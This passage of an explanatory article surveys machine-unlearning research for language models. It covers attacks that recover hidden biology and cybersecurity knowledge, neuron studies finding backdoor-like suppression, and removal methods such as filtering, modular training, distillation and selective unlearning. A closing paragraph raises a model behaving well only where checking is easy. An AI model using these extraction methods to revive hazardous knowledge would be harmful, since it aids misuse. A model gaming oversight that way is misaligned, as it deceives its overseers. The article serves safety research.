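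A second model then wrote prompts to draw out the facts and revised the ones that didn't work, while a third scored how much of the right answer each response revealed. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 87.5% on the unprotected model. Plain questions in seven other languages revealed the facts only 2.95% of the time, so a test that used only translated questions would have missed nearly all of the leakage. The scoring is imprecise. Any leakage score above 0.2 counted as a success, and a human assessment agreed with the judge on seven of the ten responses checked.

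Gupta and colleagues tested whether prompts could extract biographies that the model had learned in fine-tuning. The main RTT results concern what stays in the weights from pretraining, so the percentages from the two studies are not comparable. Both studies found that RMU left information recoverable, including the invented birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiment.

### Looking inside unlearned models

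Researchers can also examine what unlearning changed inside a model. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) examined neurons, the small units that make up each layer, and found that widely used methods typically add neurons that suppress the knowledge and leave intact the ones that carry it. Later training can disrupt or bypass the suppressing neurons, which brings the knowledge back. This would explain why RTT works so well on such methods.

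The broadest study of this kind is Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which Anthropic published in November 2026. They took publicly released models that other developers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and compared their neurons with those of the original models. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge.

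According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, some of the unlearned models did little better than guessing on the usual test, in which a model picks a letter from A to D. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probability each model gave to the full text of each answer. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Nobody had retrained these models, so the objection about filling a gap doesn't apply.

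The other nine had not necessarily lost the knowledge. With two methods, K-FADE and CUT, only 32% to 47% of the right answers ranked first. Unlearning had shifted the models' internal signals in one direction, and when the researchers cancelled that shift, the share rose to between 72% and 84%. In a few models, resetting several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their original values also made some suppressed answers rank first again. This is weaker evidence, because the reset itself might restore a little information.

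According to 新智元, the methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. Gradient ascent, TAR and two related methods let the answer form partway through the layers, then suppressed it near the output. Other methods installed something like a switch, which scrambled the model's computation whenever it read text about cybersecurity. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Unlike Roger's imagined password, this trigger turns the forgetting on. The methods that had looked most successful on the usual test were of this second type, so even the lowest scores didn't show that the knowledge had been removed.

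Roger has said he would be cautious about using such analyses to evaluate unlearning, especially when developers have optimised a method against them. He trusts retraining more, because it tends to reveal the knowledge if it is present. His caution is a reason to keep running RTT even when a model's neurons show no sign of the knowledge, but it hardly weakens a finding that the knowledge is still there.

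## Ways to remove knowledge, and how they have fared

The unlearning methods of 2024 mostly hid knowledge, but in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* Roger named three approaches to removing it that looked promising to him: teaching a model false facts, reversing the process by which it memorised the true ones, and filtering the pretraining text. Other researchers have since tried three more: confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that they can delete, training a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one, and making unlearning more selective.

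Only some of these approaches remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Data filtering instead produces a model that never learned the material, which is just as useful for safety but doesn't help with a model that has already been trained.

| Approach | When the developer acts | Largest model tested | Attack used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | After pretraining | 8 billion weights | RTT |
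| Reversing memorisation | After pretraining | No working method | None |
| Data filtering | Before pretraining | 6.9 billion | Fine-tuning on the missing subject |
| Removable modules | During pretraining | 5 billion | Fine-tuning on the missing subject |
| Unlearning, then distillation | After pretraining, by training a second model | 2 billion | Fine-tuning on the missing subject |
| Selective unlearning | After pretraining | 9 billion | RTT |

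Unlike RTT, fine-tuning on the missing subject reteaches some of it, so researchers who use this attack need a comparison model that never saw the material.

### Teaching false facts

A developer can rewrite documents about a subject to include invented information, then fine-tune the model on them. If the inventions are convincing enough, the model can't tell them from the truth, which Roger considers almost as bad as knowing nothing. Deeb and Roger tried the simplest version, RIA, but RTT recovered most of the pretrained facts.

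One possible reason is that RIA's wrong answers contradict each other. The model reads that Juan Carlos became king in 1971, in 1973 and in 1978, which gives it no single false date to learn. Researchers including Roger developed a more careful technique in 2025, synthetic document fine-tuning. The developer describes a false version of the world, has a language model write many documents set in it, and fine-tunes the target model on them. The researchers reported that the technique could insert all but the most implausible beliefs, and they tried it for unlearning.

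Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, followed this up without Roger and found that the technique often, but not always, implants what they regard as genuine beliefs. To test what makes the documents work, they started with poor ones, some with unfilled placeholders for names, and had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the false world and having them state its facts directly brought large gains, while realism mattered much less. This fits the suspicion about RIA, but it doesn't show that the true facts are gone, since a model may give the false date every time and still have the right one in its weights.

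The false facts must also not follow a rule that an attacker could reverse, such as replacing every fact with its opposite. Roger also had ethical worries, including that ordinary users might believe the false facts. People might also catalogue them, or sample many answers and check them against an outside source. A laboratory that lies to its own models might also find it harder to make credible promises to them, such as promises to pay them.

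### Reversing memorisation

Roger's second hope was that researchers could work out how to reverse a model's learning of something, given the documents it learned it from. He had no particular method in mind, but thought that good interpretability research, which studies how networks work internally, should eventually find one.

So far, interpretability has been more useful for exposing hidden knowledge, as in Shone and Dunlap's neuron study, than for deleting it. One reader of Roger's post commented that researchers had not managed to interpret the circuits that store large collections of unrelated facts, and that these circuits may be inherently hard to interpret.

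Cruder attempts to find the knowledge and delete it have also disappointed. In *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* (2025), a progress report on hundreds of small experiments, Filip Sondej and his collaborators describe trying, without success, to delete neurons that were active on the forget set and inactive on the retain set. Deleting individual weights worked much better, but fine-tuning still restored the knowledge. Other researchers had already found that a model can quickly relearn a deleted concept by repurposing neurons with similar meanings, as Sondej and Yang recount in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025).

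### Filtering the pretraining text

Roger treated filtering the pretraining data as a fallback in case removal proved too hard, and he had doubts about it. The filter has to remove enough that a large model can't guess the rest, but leave enough for the model to be competent in neighbouring subjects. It also has to work the first time, because a developer can't easily repeat a large pretraining run and experiments on small models are only partly informative.

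O'Brien et al. (2025) ran the largest test of filtering. They pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (another word for weights) on text from which they had filtered material relevant to biological weapons. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such material, whereas safeguards added after training had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. O'Brien et al. saw no damage to unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied by a prompt or a search tool, a gap Roger had conceded.

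O'Brien et al. filtered whole documents, but a document can be harmless apart from a few sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from short quotations in English pages. They therefore used a classifier to mark individual unwanted tokens, then either left those tokens in the text without training the model to predict them or replaced them with a placeholder. In models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, they tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology.

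At the largest model size, a model trained on unfiltered text needed less than 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as a model trained with tokens replaced by placeholders. Compared with a model trained with whole documents filtered out, it needed about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, and was ten times more robust to fine-tuning attacks than a model treated with a leading unlearning method. It also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, which eases the worry that a model has to know about a danger in order to refuse to discuss it.

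Filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging given Roger's doubts about small experiments. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. But both results measure how far a filtered model falls behind an unfiltered one of the same size. Misuse risk depends on a model's absolute ability, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that bigger models are still better than smaller ones at the subjects they were meant to lack.

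Larger models may also learn more from the few passages a filter misses. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier made filtering less effective, though a developer with enough pretraining compute could compensate by setting the classifier to discard more text. No one knows how much text a frontier developer would have to discard, and the models in these experiments are too small to show this.

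### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Roger wanted several variants of a model, most without knowledge of virology and a few with it. With filtering, each variant needs its own pretraining run. Gradient routing, which Cloud et al. introduced in 2024, could produce all the variants in one run.

For each piece of text, training computes a gradient, which specifies how to change each weight so that the model predicts that text better. Normally all the weights change. In gradient routing, the developer labels the text and blocks some of the changes, so that virology papers, for example, mainly change the weights in a region reserved for virology. The developer can delete that region after training.

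Shilov et al. (2025) refined the idea in a method called SGTM, which they tested on models of up to 254 million parameters. They removed one language from a bilingual model and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. After SGTM, attackers needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore the lost knowledge as after RMU. When some labels were wrong, SGTM also gave a better trade-off between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest than filtering did.

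Roland and colleagues went further with GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). In each layer they add a small module for every restricted subject beside the large core that handles everything else. The layer's output is

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where h_in is the layer's input, Eᵢ is the core or one of the modules, and mᵢ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module both help with the prediction. The module always learns from the result, and the core learns from it only some of the time. The developer sets how often. Less learning in the core gives a cleaner separation but a weaker grasp of virology when the module is on.

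In their most realistic experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Switching off a subject's module removed knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering had, with little effect on general performance. One training run yields 16 versions of the model, because each of the four modules can be on or off. They also switched on all four modules at once, which they had never done in training, and virology performance held steady.

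They then fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each missing subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while most of the knowledge came back in a model treated with MaxEnt, an ordinary unlearning method. The attack was small compared with that of O'Brien et al., who had used up to 600 times as much text, and Roland and colleagues expect that a larger attack would partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

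GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data. A filter that treats unlabelled text as harmless lets the dangerous part through. The filtered model then predicted the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. They suspect that once a module has specialised in a subject, it absorbs most of what the model learns from similar text, labelled or not. However, they removed the labels at random, and a real classifier is more likely to miss the same kinds of passage repeatedly.

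A simpler method did as well when all the labels were present. It trains a base model on filtered text, then fine-tunes a small, detachable set of weights for each subject, much like Roger's fallback of a minimal base model. But its performance fell when several sets were active together, and it had no protection against missing labels.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predict text, not whether they can carry out dangerous tasks, and they don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. GRAM protects only the copies from which the developer has deleted a module,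 so a thief or an insider who obtained the complete weights would have the dangerous knowledge too.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Gradient routing requires a developer to decide before pretraining which knowledge they may later need to remove. In June 2025, Bruce Lee and his collaborators proposed a method that lets the developer decide after pretraining. It uses distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next word. Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

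The idea rests on an experiment that Lee describes in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). The team trained one model on everything and another, the "oracle", only on permitted material. They then trained the first model, and a third with random starting weights, to match the oracle's outputs. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the oracle. When the team fine-tuned them on the forbidden material, the first model relearned it quickly, while the third learned it about as slowly as the oracle. This is strong evidence for Roger's distinction between hiding and removing knowledge, since two models with nearly the same outputs differed in what their weights contained.

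The team applied ordinary unlearning to a teacher model, then distilled it into a fresh student model. They tried to remove Korean from a model that also knew English, and multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. The students always resisted relearning better than their teachers, and sometimes nearly as well as models trained on filtered data. When the unlearning was weak, as with RMU on arithmetic, the teacher's outputs passed some of the skill to the student, which then relearned it quickly.

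To use less computation than starting from scratch, the team also tried adding random noise to the unlearned model's weights and then repairing the model by distillation. They called this UNDO. More noise gave more robustness but took longer to repair. Reaching half the robustness of filtering took about 30% of the computation needed to train from scratch. On WMDP, UNDO made a 2-billion-parameter model more resistant to relearning, but the team struggled to restore its general performance.

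Roger liked the idea but found these results underwhelming. He had hoped that 1% of the pretraining computation might give nearly perfect robustness, and he suggested aiming the noise at particular weights. He also asked how distilling from an RMU model differed from filtering. As he understood it, such a model produces noise when a text looks harmful and otherwise behaves as before, so in effect it acts as a filter. A developer could train a classifier on the same few labelled examples and use it to decide what the student learns.

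Addie Foote, one of the authors, answered that a teacher can leak a secret while predicting harmless text. Suppose a company has data centres in two towns and the developer removes every sentence that mentions the first. When the student trains on a sentence about the second town, a teacher that knows about both will still give the first town a high probability, and the student will learn it. An unlearned teacher should not do this. Roger accepted the point in principle but guessed, with about 60% confidence, that an RMU model would leak too. The authors had not tested whether it would.

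The authors also defended their figures. Their attack used the best of nine learning rates, and under it even the arithmetic model that had never seen the forbidden material reached 50%. Roger granted that a low-compute run of UNDO could be a useful trial before a developer committed to a full distillation. Strong protection still requires something close to a new training run, though a developer who was going to distil the model anyway would need much less extra compute.

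By November 2025 Lee had come to suspect that no method can remove knowledge from a trained model both robustly and with little compute. In his view a network learns a structure that supports many abilities at once, rather than storing each one separately, so removing one means rebuilding much of that structure. He thinks heavy damage to the weights is a necessary first step.

### More selective unlearning

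Sondej and Yang concluded almost the opposite, that unlearning fails because it does too much damage. When they made a small model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, the same changes weakened its recall of Madrid as the capital of Spain 84% as much. Unlearning had disturbed something general, perhaps the meaning of "capital". An attacker who retrains the model on other capitals repairs the general part, which also restores the fact about Paris.

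Sondej and Yang's method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), tries to remove specific facts without disturbing what many facts have in common. Each change to a weight is the product of two signals, the activity flowing into a layer and the gradient flowing back to it. Sondej and Yang find the directions in which each signal varies most across the forget set, which tend to be common to many facts. They subtract those directions from both signals before multiplying, so the change mostly affects what is specific to one fact. They also stop once the model's loss on ordinary text has risen by 0.1%, because they found that further unlearning was usually reversible.

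They tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with an attack modelled on RTT. After retraining, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best older method on WMDP's biology questions, and 30 times on its cybersecurity questions. The ratios are this large mainly because the older methods' reductions were almost zero. CIR took less than three seconds per fact on one processor.

Xiao and colleagues extended the method in 2026 and put both versions through RTT. They argue that the fraction of an unlearning change that retraining reverses in a given direction is roughly

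1 − exp(−c σ² T),

where σ² is how much the model's activity varies in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Changes along the most variable directions therefore disappear within a few steps, and changes along the others last much longer. Their addition, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the variable directions from the goal of unlearning as well as from the weight changes. The table gives accuracy on V, where guessing would score 25%.

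| Forget set | Original model | RMU after RTT | CIR after RTT | CIR with MCU after RTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 49.8% | 29.7% | 26.4% |
| Years | 68.4% | 64.3% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

CIR with MCU left about 20% of the original accuracy on cybersecurity, 14% on Years and 4% on biology, after subtracting 25 points for guessing. Xiao and colleagues did not retrain the original model for comparison, so these are not quite recovery rates, but they are far below anything Deeb and Roger found for pretrained facts. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%. MCU also improved on CIR in two other models, of 8 and 9 billion parameters.

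Lee's pessimism now looks too broad, at least for isolated facts. But Lee's team removed whole abilities, such as Korean, and let the attacker retrain the model on them, whereas Sondej and Yang removed a few hundred facts and let the attacker train the model only on other facts.

The WMDP results also rest on few questions. After Sondej and Yang's filtering, V contained only about 22 questions on biology and 33 on cybersecurity, so each question counted for three to five percentage points. Xiao and colleagues filtered WMDP in the same way. Removing all of virology would mean unlearning far more facts, and Sondej and Yang note that the existing text collections for this purpose contain mostly harmless material. Unlearning a fact in one language may also leave it largely intact in others, since the changes that erased the French capital in English carried over only weakly to Russian and Portuguese.

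When Sondej published the progress report in June 2025, Roger had questioned a more ambitious use of such methods. Sondej hoped to unlearn tendencies such as deceptiveness and power-seeking before a model went through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful behaviour. Roger asked what information this would remove. If developers can recognise bad behaviour, they can penalise it directly, and a model might learn to behave well where checking is easy and badly where it is hard. Sondej agreed that "unlearning" might be a misleading name, but hoped that more selective updates would help with penalties too. When Sondej tried the selective technique on a tendency to make threats, fine-tuning still brought the threats back.
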